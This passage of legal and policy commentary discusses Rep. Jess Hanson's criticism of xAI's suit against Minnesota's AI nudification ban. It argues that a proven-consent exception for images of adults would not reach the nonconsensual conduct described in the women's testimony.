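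In the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Hanson, the bill's House author, called xAI's suit "absolutely disgusting" and said the law protects children from sexual exploitation. The case is easiest where it concerns children, but the dispute in court is mainly about adults. For images of adults, an exception for proven consent would address xAI's best example without protecting the man described in the women's testimony, who had not asked any of them for consent.
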